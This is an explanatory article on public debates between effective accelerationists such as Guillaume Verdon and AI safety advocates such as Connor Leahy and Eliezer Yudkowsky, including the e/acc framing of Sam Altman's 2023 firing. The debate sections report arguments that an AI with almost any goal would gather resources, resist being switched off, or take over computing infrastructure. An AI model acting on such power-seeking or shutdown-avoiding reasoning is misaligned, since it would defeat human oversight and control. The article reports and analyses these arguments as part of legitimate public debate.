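# Public debates between effective accelerationists and AI safety advocates

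## Who are the two sides, and how did they come to argue in public?

Effective accelerationism (usually shortened to e/acc, pronounced "ee-ack") is a movement that began on Twitter (now X) in 2022. Its supporters hold that technology, especially artificial intelligence, should advance as fast as possible. Their main opponents are AI safety advocates, who argue that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction, and that its development needs precautions, limits or a halt. Since early 2023 the two sides have argued in live audio rooms on X, on podcasts and in a few moderated debates.

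### What each side holds

The fullest early statement of e/acc is *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which two pseudonymous founders, Beff Jezos and Bayeslord, wrote in July 2022. Their argument starts from thermodynamics. The physicist Jeremy England has proposed that matter tends to rearrange itself into forms that capture and use up more energy, and that life is one such form. The founders infer that the universe favours civilisations that capture more free energy (energy available to do work), and that people ought to help this process along. They therefore measure progress by growth in energy use. Dodds pointed out in *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future* (February 2024) that England's theory is contested. Even if the theory is right, a claim about what the universe favours does not settle what people should do. One reader of the *Notes*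 illustrated this with a doctor who declines to treat a cancer patient because her body will return useful nutrients to the soil.

Their case for markets borrows from the biologist Ronald Fisher, who showed that the average fitness of a population rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness within it. The founders apply this to companies and cultures. They argue that an economy adapts quickly when many firms try different things, and that regulators slow it down by narrowing the range of permitted experiments. Fisher's theorem concerns inherited differences among organisms, so it applies to firms only by analogy. The founders add that regulators see only part of a complex system and rely on models too simple to control it. On both grounds, they oppose most regulation of AI. By 2026 Jezos had softened this position slightly. On the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast, Manifold, he said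 that some AI regulation might be acceptable in principle, but that he thought it best to have none until people understood how the technology works.

Most supporters judge the danger from AI itself negligible. One contributor to *What is up with e/acc*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, reported that they think a rogue AI vanishingly unlikely, or at least unlikely enough that AI would save far more lives than it would be expected to take. Another replied that many supporters, Jezos included, seem more interested in AI as humanity's successor. The *Notes*, which profess "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for intelligence, support the second reading for the founders. However, both founders have repeatedly said they support alignment work, meaning efforts to make AI systems act in accordance with human welfare. The label also covers people who care about none of this.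 The investor Nick Davidov told Dodds that for him e/acc means using the proceeds of progress to repair the harm it does.

AI safety advocates agree that the danger is serious but disagree widely about the remedy. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* describes the two documents that made their concern public. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, called on laboratories to pause the development of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked for auditing, certification and regulation. In May the Center for AI Safety warned of a "risk of extinction from AI" in a statement signed by leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, the companies building the most advanced systems. Some advocates would be content with ordinary regulation, while Eliezer Yudkowsky has called for a worldwide ban on advanced AI development, backed by military force.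 In *Will AI Actually Destroy Humanity?*, a session recorded in June 2026, Shapira defended a similarly bleak view, arguing that superintelligent AI is coming soon, that its makers will fail to align the first such systems, and that even aligned ones would lead to a lethal outcome.

Much of the money for work on AI risk comes from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good by using evidence and reasoning. The name e/acc is a jab at EA. Effective altruists and AI safety advocates only partly overlap, however. Tristan Harris, for example, came to AI from campaigning against the harms of social media. E/acc speakers tend to ignore such distinctions and call everyone on the other side "doomers" or "decels" (for decelerationists), whether they want audits or a ban.

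### The people who recur

Guillaume Verdon, the man behind the pseudonym Beff Jezos, is a Canadian physicist who worked on quantum computing at Google and now runs Extropic, an AI hardware startup. Bayeslord, his co-founder in the movement, also argued under a pseudonym. While both were still anonymous, they debated AI safety with Nathan Labenz, an AI entrepreneur and podcaster, in Moment of Zen's *Effective Accelerationism and the AI Safety Debate*. Marc Andreessen, who co-created the Mosaic web browser and co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), is the best-known supporter of e/acc. He debated the author Sam Harris in Making Sense's *Debating the Future of AI* (2023).

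On the safety side, Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which turned to the risks of AI as early as 2005. Connor Leahy helped found EleutherAI, a collective of AI researchers. According to his hosts on Deep Dive AI, he went on to found and run Conjecture, an AI safety research startup. Liron Shapira hosts Doom Debates, a podcast where he argues with people who think extinction is unlikely.

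Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the Ethereum blockchain, belongs to neither camp. His position, d/acc, is that defensive and decentralising technologies should come first. He argued for it against Verdon in *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026), an episode of the a16z crypto show. The venue was not neutral, because the show belongs to Andreessen's firm and one of its two hosts, Eddy Lazzarin, is chief technology officer of the firm's crypto arm.

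### Terms the debaters use

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Examples include a virus that kills everyone and a worldwide dictatorship that people survive but nobody can ever overthrow. A person's p(doom) is their estimate of the probability that AI leads to such a catastrophe. Emad Mostaque, the former head of Stability AI, gave a p(doom) of 50% on Shapira's podcast in 2026.

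Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. It would be fast if an AI matched a good programmer in January and outclassed every research laboratory in the world by June, and slow if the same change took thirty years. The speed matters because it determines how much time people have to notice and correct mistakes.

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine its behaviour. A developer who releases open weights lets anyone run or alter the model, and cannot recall the copies afterwards. The same is true if the weights get out by accident. In diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), a rough typed transcript of a conversation among accelerationists, one participant praises a recent leak of weights over a file-sharing network and asks for more.

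A crux is a point in a disagreement where changing your mind would change your conclusion. A commenter on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* proposed that the main crux here is whether markets by themselves push AI towards serving people. Someone who believes they do has little reason to want a regulator, but would need another plan if they stopped believing it.

The motte and bailey manoeuvre is named after a type of medieval castle whose defenders enjoyed an open courtyard (the bailey) and withdrew to a fortified mound (the motte) under attack. For example, a speaker declares that nobody should ever slow AI down, claims under questioning only that large companies sometimes shape regulation to suit themselves, and returns to the first claim when the questioning stops. The reviewer in *On the Debate Between Jezos and Leahy* complained that Verdon did something close to this. He divided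 Verdon's performance among several characters, and wished that Verdon would fully own or disown each of his positions.

The e/acc side also uses the word "hyperstition" for a belief that helps to bring about what it describes. Verdon applies it to his opponents, arguing that people who dwell on AI doom make it more likely.

### Why podcasts and X

E/acc grew out of late-night conversations in Twitter Spaces, the platform's live audio rooms. Bayeslord recalled in early 2023 that he and Verdon used to improvise at three or four in the morning for five or ten listeners, perhaps twenty. They mocked effective altruists and AI safety, and a friend in the group came up with the name. In May 2022 the Beff Jezos account announced the movement in a tweet that Verdon later conceded was a bit of a "shitpost", a deliberately unserious provocation.

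The founders kept the doctrine vague, at first by accident, and then found that vagueness helped them. Bayeslord explained that the founders were busy and did not want to write 50,000-word rebuttals for LessWrong, where many safety advocates publish, and that saying less gave critics less to attack. They also did not build organisations. Malcolm Collins, a campaigner for higher birth rates, told Dodds that he found no conferences, meetings or foundations when he looked for allies in e/acc. Critics therefore had to argue with the movement where its accounts posted. Safety advocates had institutes and nearly two decades of written argument behind them, but they reached a mass audience only after the success of ChatGPT in late 2022.

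Verdon explained his pseudonym on Manifold. He said he was working on secret projects at Google's research division X, felt watched, and wanted readers to judge his ideas without knowing his rank. He chose the pun on Jeff Bezos so that people would look for the author at Amazon. He also thought the platform's algorithm rewarded posts that provoked violent agreement or disagreement, so he took the position opposite to the prevailing one and played it as a character. Long, careful posts found few readers, whereas he could send a hundred short ones in a day, so he preferred to make nuanced arguments on podcasts. He gave this account some years later, in terms that suit him, but it is still a reason to treat posts from the Beff Jezos account as weak evidence of what he would defend in a two-hour conversation.

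On 1 December 2023, Forbes identified Verdon as the man behind the Jezos account. It relied partly on a voice comparison by the National Center for Media Forensics at the University of Colorado Denver, and defended the disclosure as a matter of public interest. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI's board had dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, which helped bring the phrase "effective accelerationism" into the mainstream, according to Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*. Mollman (2023), in *Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk are shaping our future in outer space*, reported at the end of December that few people had known who Jezos was. After the disclosure, Verdon began to speak openly under his own name. Within ten weeks of the Forbes article, he had given a long interview to the podcaster Lex Fridman, debated Leahy in MLStreetTalk's *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer* (2024) and argued for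 his views in Bankless' *Why e/acc Is Right with Beff Jezos (Guillaume Verdon)* (2024).

### The main encounters

Only some of the people who argued against safety advocates called themselves e/acc. Verdon and Bayeslord did from the start. Andreessen adopted the label gradually. In early 2023 he told the founders that he was an "un-ironic accelerationist" but was unsure whether he counted as a full effective accelerationist, and by the end of the year he had put e/acc in his X profile. Two years later he was still discussing the movement's thermodynamic roots, in *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen* (Andreessen and Ellis, 2025).

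Others made a similar case independently. The programmer George Hotz argued against a fast takeoff in a debate with Yudkowsky, Dwarkesh Podcast's *What Are the Risks of AI Superintelligence According to Hotz and Yudkowsky?* (2023), but did not appear as a representative of e/acc. In *Richard Hanania vs. Liron Shapira*, Shapira (2025) introduced Hanania, a political writer, as someone who finds the arguments for doom unconvincing. A guest who goes by Lumpenspace rejected the e/acc label when Shapira offered it, saying he cared about intelligence and evolution and not much about thermodynamics.

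The table includes three interviews with Verdon, because he made much of his case in interviews, and one conversation with a critic from outside the safety camp, the musician Grimes. She warned the founders about their rhetoric in *grimes v. e/acc* (diyhpl.us, 2023). Shapira has debated Verdon only once, in September 2023, and republished the debate with a new introduction as *I Debated Beff Jezos and His "e/acc" Army* (Shapira, 2025). Shapira attributes the lack of a second debate to cowardice, but Verdon said on Manifold that he would debate anyone one-on-one.

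| Date | Participants | Format | Length, where listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Grimes, Verdon, Bayeslord | Twitter Space, transcript at diyhpl.us | – |
| Before December 2023 | Verdon and Bayeslord with Nathan Labenz; hosts Erik Torenberg and Dan Romero | Podcast debate, Moment of Zen | More than 2 h |
| 28 June 2023 | Sam Harris and Marc Andreessen | Podcast conversation, Making Sense | 54 min in the public feed |
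| 15 August 2023 | George Hotz and Eliezer Yudkowsky; moderator Dwarkesh Patel | Live video on Twitter and YouTube, Dwarkesh Podcast | 1 h 30 min |
| September 2023 | Liron Shapira against Verdon, Bayeslord and others | X Space, republished by Shapira | 3 h 53 min with the later introduction |
| 29 December 2023 | Verdon and Lex Fridman | Podcast interview, reported by Mollman | – |
| 3 February 2024 | Verdon and Connor Leahy | Podcast debate, MLStreetTalk | 3 h |
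| 9 February 2024 | Verdon | Podcast interview, Bankless | 1 h 53 min |
| 28 June 2025 | Richard Hanania and Shapira | Podcast debate, Shapira | 1 h 53 min |
| 25 March 2026 | Vitalik Buterin and Verdon; hosts Eddy Lazzarin and Shaw Walters | Podcast debate, a16z crypto show | 1 h 38 min |
| 2026 | Verdon with Steve Hsu and the makers of the documentary *Machine God* | Podcast interview, Manifold | About 1 h 30 min or more |

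## What was argued in the recorded debates of 2023?

Moment of Zen released the e/acc founders' debate with Nathan Labenz on 11 March 2023, three days before OpenAI released GPT-4. In August George Hotz argued a similar case at greater length, first against Connor Leahy and then against Eliezer Yudkowsky.

### The e/acc founders and Nathan Labenz

Verdon and Bayeslord had most of an hour to present their movement before the discussion turned to objections. Moment of Zen's published chapter list has a short introduction, then fifteen minutes on how e/acc differs from effective altruism and nineteen on the claim that e/acc works from the bottom up. The objections start at minute 56, and Labenz's case for safety starts at minute 66. These two parts together take up 28 minutes of an episode that lasts more than two hours.

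Effective accelerationists and effective altruists disagree about who should decide what is worth doing. Effective altruists compare causes and send money to those they judge best. A day after the episode came out, Verdon told Grimes that he would instead let capitalism weigh a portfolio of bets and give less to whatever proves less useful. He regards the market as a form of AI. Grimes replied that capitalism should be intelligent but currently isn't. Verdon's method also depends on learning from failures, so it can't handle a failure that nobody survives.

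One chapter of the episode is titled "Why AI safety is the wrong frame". Bayeslord gave his reasons for this view in the Grimes conversation, which diyhpl.us transcribed. He supported alignment work because people want tools that are predictable and follow instructions. But he complained that people who seek power and regulation take over the word "safety", so that anyone who opposes requiring a licence to use an advanced chip appears to oppose reliable software. Verdon went further and called himself more in favour of alignment than many doomers. He objected to a popular cartoon of a language model as a monster behind a smiling mask. He said that such a model reflects humanity, so anyone who sees a monster in it must think people are monsters.

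That argument works against some proposals for regulation, but it does not address a question from a later chapter of the episode, whether people are now in the position Neanderthals were in before modern humans arrived. Someone who fears that people will meet the same fate doubts that AI will remain a tool.

The episode's last chapters deal with the hidden harms of dwelling on dangers. In the Grimes conversation, a participant named Amjad gave the example of OpenAI, which at first withheld its 2019 language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. He said that the feared harm never came, and that similar caution over later models had deprived the world of three years of compounding progress. He added that Meta's Llama model had just become available to anyone with a laptop, and nothing had changed. Grimes answered that a few quiet days after a release proved little, because a year had passed between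 the leak of her home address and the day someone came to her house to try to kill her.

Her reply was the best objection anyone raised in that conversation, but the group did not pursue it. Bayeslord praised Anthropic's interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, and conceded that people from Yudkowsky's circle were doing important work. Towards the end he said he was still struggling to find the real points of tension. Grimes thought the only tension was in how the two sides communicated.

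### Why Hotz belongs in this account

Leahy argued the safety side on Machine Learning Street Talk in debates with Hotz and, in 2023, with the investor Joseph Jacks. Hotz became known for breaking the protections on the iPhone and PlayStation 3, and later founded a company that makes driver-assistance systems.

Hotz told Leahy that he did not belong to e/acc, though he called "something more like effective accelerationism" one of two philosophically acceptable positions. The other was that of Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who wanted to destroy industrial technology. Hotz's debates are relevant because he defended two claims that e/acc speakers rely on: that AI will not improve explosively, and that spreading it widely is safer than restricting it. He also accepted more of his opponents' premises than Verdon and Bayeslord usually do, which makes it easier to see where the two sides disagree.

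### Hotz against Leahy

Hotz opened by agreeing that machines would overtake people, but said people could still influence who would hold the new power. He compared the world to a chicken farm, where one man rules many chickens because he is cleverer. He feared that a government or company would own a superintelligent machine while he had none, though he did not fear living among such machines. He wanted an AI of his own to defend him against manipulation.

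Leahy agreed that misuse was a serious danger but doubted that anyone would get far enough to misuse a superintelligence. He argued that nobody knew how to control one, and that on the current course nobody would learn in time. He expected such systems to fight or trade among themselves and ignore humanity. He thought the technical problem could be solved if enough capable people worked on it for about ten years. He described coordination as a technology that people can improve, and pointed out that strangers now meet peacefully, whereas two male chimpanzees from rival bands would probably fight.

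Hotz attributed that peace to fear of the state. Leahy asked why Hotz then did not live in Somalia, where the state was weak. Hotz answered that he was like a tiger in a zoo, too weak to give up regular meals, and added that he had a better chance of building an escape rocket in America. They discussed politics until the host asked them, half an hour into the show, to return to AI.

Much of the later difficulty came from different uses of the word "alignment". Hotz said early on that alignment was easy, because an AI that runs on your own computer is on your side. Leahy challenged him to build a model that nobody could trick into breaking its rules. Hotz said he could not, but that this was a matter of exploitability, not alignment. Later he said he did not believe in AI alignment at all, since nobody could say which values a machine should follow. He had first used the word to mean loyalty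 to an owner, and then to mean a correct set of values. Leahy was instead worried about whether a very capable system would go on caring about people, whoever owned it.

The strongest exchange was about whether AI would seek power. Hotz argued that people seek power because they evolved to fight, and that AI would have no such history. Leahy answered that a chess program built only to win will trade a pawn for a queen, because a queen can do everything a pawn can and more. In the same way, he argued, a system with almost any goal has reason to gather resources and stay switched on. Hotz conceded that power-seeking was inevitable in a certain kind of optimiser, though he did not expect it from GPT models. He then questioned whether such a system would succeed. He said an AI a hundred times smarter than people could take over Microsoft's cloud computers, but not if an equally capable AI were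 guarding them.

This is a good argument against a takeover by a single machine, but it does not show that the guard would remain loyal to people. Hotz said that many inconsistent AIs would pull society in every direction, and Leahy replied that none of those directions had to include humans.

Both men also made concessions on policy. Leahy said GPT-4 alone posed practically no danger. Hotz said he would be more afraid of an equally capable system that had learned from simple rules, as some game-playing programs do, rather than from human writing. Leahy had proposed a temporary limit on the computation used to train a model. Hotz thought Leahy's numbers were far too low, but suggested barring any organisation from holding more than half of the world's computing power, or perhaps 20%. Leahy objected that a share is a poor measure of danger if some laboratories have much better software. He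 estimated that more than a hundred groups already had enough hardware to do enormous damage with the right program.

Hotz and Leahy made no further progress once Leahy asked about a weapon that anyone could build in a kitchen and no one could defend against. Hotz said that in such a world everyone was dead anyway. Leahy thought people might still agree not to build it. Hotz replied that an agreement on that scale would need an "unbelievable degree of tyranny", and that he would rather die. He accepted that AI would bring some doomsday device closer, but held that a pause was worse than publishing everything. By then he was saying which risks he preferred and no longer disputing the size of the risk.

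### Hotz against Yudkowsky on the speed of AI progress

Hotz met Yudkowsky on the Dwarkesh Podcast on 15 August. He began by accepting two of Yudkowsky's premises, that an AI could improve itself and that a highly intelligent system could have any goal. But he denied that a program could rapidly improve itself inside a data centre and then kill everyone with microscopic diamond robots, which he called an extraordinary claim that needed extraordinary evidence. Yudkowsky answered that his argument depended on the gap between the abilities of machines and people becoming large enough, not on how quickly it did so, and he asked Hotz how large a gap would be fatal.

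Hotz conceded that people would be in trouble if they faced intelligences billions of times smarter than humanity, according to an exchange that a reader quoted in *summary of and thoughts on the hotz yudkowsky debate*, a discussion on LessWrong.

Hotz insisted, however, that timing mattered. He said that politicians would want to know whether superintelligence was one, ten or a thousand years away before they acted, and that a slow approach would leave time to solve alignment. Yudkowsky said that the outcome was much easier to predict than the date, and that he had seen the people working on alignment and did not expect them to succeed. Hotz ruled out superintelligence within ten years and said several times that they agreed there would be no sudden explosion. Yudkowsky corrected him each time, explaining that he had only said his conclusion did not depend on one.

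One viewer, in *Some thoughts on George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky*, agreed with Hotz that timing matters but criticized him for treating an unknown date as a distant one. The viewer also thought Yudkowsky had dismissed a real disagreement about speed. Both criticisms seem fair, since slower AI progress would not remove the danger Yudkowsky describes but would change what people could do about it.

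The next day, writing as geohot (2023) in *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Hotz estimated that the world's machines can together perform 2 zettaflops (2 × 10²¹ operations a second) and the world's people 160,000 zettaflops. The machines' computing power would have to double 16 times to catch up. The world adds about 0.5 zettaflops a year, so he put the doubling time at four years, which means machines would catch up in some 65 years. He wrote that the economy might come to double every two years as machines took over work, compared with about every 23 years now, and added, "That doesn't sound like doom, that sounds awesome!"

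The result depends on its assumptions. Growth of 0.5 on a base of 2 is 25% a year, and at a steady 25% the total doubles in about three years, not four. The figure for humanity implies 20 petaflops (2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second) for each brain. A participant in *summary of and thoughts on the hotz yudkowsky debate* thought Hotz's estimate for the brain was ten to a hundred times too high. With the faster doubling and the lower brain estimate, the machines catch up in 30 to 40 years. Even the outcome Hotz welcomed is drastic, since an economy that doubles every two years grows 32-fold in a decade.

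Yudkowsky had a more basic objection to adding up brains. He and Hotz discussed the 1999 game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who voted on their moves over the internet. Hotz believed the crowd would have won easily with more practice. Yudkowsky replied that no number of people could beat the chess program Stockfish 15, however much they practised. Hotz's calculation assumes that people and machines pool their abilities about equally well, and the chess example counts against that.

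They also disagreed about how much more efficient than the brain physics allows machines to be. The Landauer limit is the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. Hotz thinks the brain operates close to this limit, which would mean that machines cannot become much more efficient than people. Yudkowsky estimated in the debate that the brain uses about a million times the minimum, while the LessWrong participant put the factor nearer ten thousand. A rough calculation supports the participant's estimate. At body temperature, the brain's 20 watts would be enough for nearly 10²² erasures a second at the limit. If each of Hotz's 2 × 10¹⁶ operations erased a hundred bits, the brain would still be using a few thousand times the minimum.

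### Would the machines fight each other or cooperate?

Yudkowsky compared people to planets. Some AIs would be moons that helped them, but others would be suns, and no collection of planets and moons outweighs a sun. He expected the most capable systems to work together, because fighting wastes resources and two sufficiently intelligent parties would find an agreement that left both better off than a war. Hotz asked why the opposing sides would be people and machines, when people fight wars among themselves. He expected the machines to fight each other.

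The dispute came down to whether superintelligent machines could cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players either cooperates or defects. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and the other gets none. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Yudkowsky thought that superintelligent machines would find a way to cooperate even if they played only once. Hotz was "99% sure" that complex systems in the real world could not, and was delighted to have found a definite disagreement. In his post, Hotz traces the disagreement to the form that AI will take. Formal systems might be able to prove things about each other, but he expects AI to remain a mass of numbers that nobody can read.

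Mathematicians have shown that programs can cooperate if they can read each other's code. Suppose two programs follow the same rule: cooperate if you can prove that the other will cooperate with you, and otherwise defect. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb resolves the rule's apparent circularity. If a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement itself. The statement "both programs cooperate" meets this condition, because if it were provable, each program would find the proof and cooperate, making it true. The statement is therefore provable, and both programs cooperate. Neither would cooperate with a program that defects.

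Hotz knew of this research but doubted that it was useful, writing that someone in a negotiation would hardly hand over their source code. A participant in *summary of and thoughts on the hotz yudkowsky debate* objected that a machine has no sure way to tell whether the code it receives is the code its rival runs. Another suggested that each side could submit a simple, readable program to negotiate on its behalf, but admitted that both would still need a reason to honour the result. The mathematics therefore refutes the claim that cooperation is impossible in principle, but doesn't show that systems like today's would manage it.

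Assuming a single game also favours Hotz, because players who meet repeatedly can punish a defector in later rounds. With the payoffs above, the threat never to cooperate again is enough to keep both cooperating if the chance of another round is at least one half. One LessWrong reader observed more simply that cooperation is widespread among people, even though they too can gain by robbing each other. The threat fails, however, if the first betrayal destroys the victim, as it might in a war between superintelligent machines.

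Whether the machines would cooperate with one another does not settle whether people would survive. The moderator, Dwarkesh Patel, asked Hotz why endless conflict among machines should save humanity. Hotz had said earlier that machines would go after easier material first, such as Jupiter, and that any later threat was a problem for future generations. Yudkowsky objected that exponential growth does not leave such long gaps. Hotz's position was weakest on this point. Even if he was right that the machines would never cooperate, he had argued only for a delay, and people could still die as bystanders in the machines' wars.

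### What the formats allowed

Neither host in August planned to moderate much. Tim Scarfe of Machine Learning Street Talk introduced Hotz and Leahy like boxers, promised to step in only if the debate got out of hand, and took no live questions to "maximize the carnage". Patel said at the start that he would mostly stay out of the way, but with about three minutes left he asked one of the most useful questions of his debate, the one about human survival.

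Scarfe gave Hotz and Leahy 90 minutes, with ten minutes each for opening statements, but nobody divided up the rest. In the last two minutes Leahy returned to the technical question he had put first in his opening statement. He said that if someone could show him how to make an AI care about people, the problem would be solved and they could talk about acceleration again. Hotz doubted that it was possible and said there was no time to discuss it.

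Liron Shapira's argument with e/acc supporters on X in September 2023 ran for almost four hours, but the extra time did not help either. According to Shapira's published chapter list, Bayeslord joined after an hour and Verdon about nine minutes later, and the conversation moved through chaos theory, computer viruses and the Roman Empire. Shapira faced several opponents in turn, none of whom had to defend what the others had said.

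Miessler (2023), in *Thoughts on the Eliezer vs. Hotz AI Safety Debate*, complained that about 90% of such discussions is "heat instead of light". He wanted the speakers to identify one disagreement, state their positions, hear the rebuttal and decide whether they had resolved it before moving to the next. Hotz and Yudkowsky could not do this because they had never agreed on what each had to show. Hotz argued as if refuting any step in Yudkowsky's scenario would show that people were safe, while Yudkowsky considered several steps, including the diamond robots, not essential to his argument. An agreed motion, such as that people will survive if many superintelligent machines compete, would have required Hotz to defend the claim he most needed.

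## How did e/acc accounts turn Sam Altman's firing into a story of a coup?

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a video call and removed its president, Greg Brockman, as chairman. The directors explained only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. According to *OpenAI: Facts from a Weekend*, by the AI blogger Zvi, they gave Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, one minute's warning. On Sunday night they appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch who had spoken in favour of slowing AI down, to run the company. On Monday Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman, and nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to follow them unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the four directors who had fired Altman, signed the employees' letter. Overnight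 on 21–22 November the parties agreed to bring Altman back under a new board.

### What the accounts posted

By Sunday afternoon, e/acc supporters had settled on blaming "doomers" for Altman's firing, an explanation the board had not given. *Billionaire 'techno-optimist' Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman* (Lichtenberg, 2023) collected their posts for Fortune. Matt Parlmer, who runs a company called General Fabrication, told "doomer people" that they had "shot your shot with this ridiculous stunt" and that polite company would now shun them. Verdon, still anonymous as Beff Jezos, added the claim that this had always been their plan: "Infiltrate. Subvert. Co-opt." He predicted that nobody would trust effective altruists or doomers again, and advised his followers to keep their own boards "e/acc-friendly rather than EA-inclined". Andreessen posted "E/acc!" on Saturday and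 reposted a thread that led back to Parlmer's message.

The word "coup" did not come from e/acc. Sutskever responded to it within a day of the firing, saying that he understood why people chose it but that the board had been doing its duty to the nonprofit's mission. Journalists used it too, including some who doubted that effective altruism explained much. Verdon added an account of who was behind the firing and what they had plotted. Others were more careful. *OpenAI's crackup is another black eye for effective altruism* (Roberts, 2023) reports that Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, began his attack on the board with a condition, "If this is really some EA, decel, AI safety coup".

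The full story combines four claims: that the directors who fired Altman were effective altruists, that they wanted to slow AI down, that they or their allies had infiltrated OpenAI for this purpose, and that by firing him they discredited the AI safety movement. Someone could accept any one of these and reject the rest.

### Were the directors effective altruists?

Two of the four directors who fired Altman had ties to effective altruism. Helen Toner, director of strategy at a Georgetown University think tank, had worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to the movement and the largest funder of AI safety work. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, sat on the board of Effective Ventures, one of the movement's central organisations. Yet OpenAI had told a journalist that none of its directors were effective altruists. Gizmodo's *'Magic Intelligence in the Sky'* mocked that denial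 shortly before the firing, so people looking for a hidden connection could already point to one.

Journalists disagreed about how many directors had ties to effective altruism. Roberts wrote of at least two. Semafor's *The AI industry turns against its favorite philosophy* (2023) counted three, including Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora, and described Sutskever as generally sympathetic. Orlowski's *Sam Altman and the cult of effective altruism* (2023) called the whole board "EA enthusiasts".

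Obsolete's *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?* replies to Semafor and argues persuasively that D'Angelo was not an effective altruist. Semafor's evidence was that he had worked at Facebook with Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, sat on the board of Moskovitz's software company, and had voiced similar worries about AI. None of the long-standing effective altruists whom Obsolete asked considered him one of them. His name had never appeared on the movement's main forum, where Toner's had appeared 87 times and McCauley's 24. On Sutskever, Obsolete pointed out that Alan Turing and Stephen Hawking also worried about intelligent machines. But it agreed with Semafor that OpenAI's blanket denial had been false.

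Two members of a six-person board could not have dismissed anyone on their own. Altman and Brockman were very unlikely to vote against themselves, so Toner and McCauley needed both D'Angelo and Sutskever to vote with them.

### Did they want to slow AI down?

Newspapers and magazines took up this claim more readily than the others. McMillan and Seetharaman's (2023) Wall Street Journal article had a subheading that presented the firing as proof of EA's influence and of "its view that AI development must slow down" (the essayist Gwern lists the subheading in full). CJR's *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry* (2023) was more cautious. It reported that "some observers" thought Toner wanted to go slowly while Altman raised money to go faster, and it also described a rival theory about a research breakthrough, which other sources had already doubted.

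The Daily Beast's opinion piece *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI's Sam Altman Firing Fiasco* inferred the same motive, arguing that the reason must have been ideology because an OpenAI executive had ruled out malfeasance. But the fuller quotation in Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* shows that in the same sentence the executive, Brad Lightcap, also ruled out anything related to safety. He blamed a breakdown in communication. Shear also denied that the board had fired Altman over any specific disagreement on safety, and said he would not have taken the job without the board's support for selling OpenAI's models.

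These denials are weaker evidence than they seem, because neither man had been on the board, and Shear never got a full explanation from it, according to *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board*, a second account by Zvi. There was also evidence for a safety motive. Sutskever told employees that the board had acted to make sure advanced AI benefits everyone. In *20th November 2023*, the programmer Willison (2023) thought that reporting in The Atlantic strongly supported the theory of a split between those who wanted to sell products quickly and those who wanted to proceed carefully.

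The New York Times then reported that the directors had been feuding for more than a year, partly over who should fill the empty seats. Willison, in *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding*, called this the first glimmer of an explanation he had seen, and Zvi based his second account on it. In October Toner had co-written a paper that compared OpenAI's safety record unfavourably with that of its rival Anthropic, and Altman reprimanded her. In Zvi's account, Altman also tried to have her removed, which would have let him reshape the board, so the other directors fired him while they still had the votes. A reader objected that no outsider could know who had started the fight.

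If Zvi was right, the directors acted when they did to keep control of the company. He presumed they wanted control so that they could insist on caution, so the two motives are hard to separate. He later put more weight on Altman's conduct. *The Battle of the Board: Ilya's Testimony* (Zvi, 2025), written after Sutskever's testimony came out, described the affair as primarily "a lying and management problem".

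### Had anyone planned it?

Verdon offered no evidence of a plan, but others tried to. Mike Solana, who runs the technology newsletter Pirate Wires, wrote in *OpenAI, the Complete Story* that "a handful of decel cult members hacked the non-profit". The Daily Beast argued that doomsayers had "hijacked" the company and traced how Toner joined its board. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, took a board seat after Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and Toner later replaced him.

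The grant is the best evidence that effective altruists deliberately sought influence at OpenAI, but it does not show that they meant to remove Altman. A participant in *Sam Altman / Open AI Discussion Thread*, a conversation among effective altruists, described the same bargain as a mistake that had helped Altman. The participant argued that the movement had given him money and credibility before it had good reason to trust him, and had then mostly refrained from criticising him.

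The board's power was also public knowledge. OpenAI's founders, including Altman, had put a nonprofit in charge and warned investors that they might never see a profit. Solana himself wrote that Altman could not have built the company without the support of effective altruists, and had accepted a nonprofit board partly to attract idealistic researchers. Orlowski went further, saying that OpenAI was founded on effective altruism's principles, in which case effective altruists had no need to infiltrate it.

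The four directors also gained their majority by chance. The board had nine members at the start of 2023, but three left during the year and the rest could not agree on replacements. Anyone planning a takeover would have had to foresee those departures and win over D'Angelo and Sutskever, and Sutskever changed sides within three days. The directors apparently consulted neither lawyers nor communications specialists before they acted. Semafor cited this as a sign of incompetence and remarked that effective altruists seemed "more effective on message boards than in boardrooms", a judgement close to the opposite of Verdon's.

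### Did the firing discredit AI safety?

The affair did considerable damage to the reputation of effective altruism (EA) and AI safety among technology investors. Zvi noted that people in those circles announced the end of EA and "doomerism" every week, but were far louder and more believable this time. Platformer, which thought the board had been right to worry, lamented that the affair had made "AI safety folks" look like laughingstocks. Roberts expected it to make EA even less popular. CJR concluded that the supporters of faster development appeared to have won, and quoted the analyst Benedict Evans, who wrote that an attempt to slow AI down would instead speed it up.

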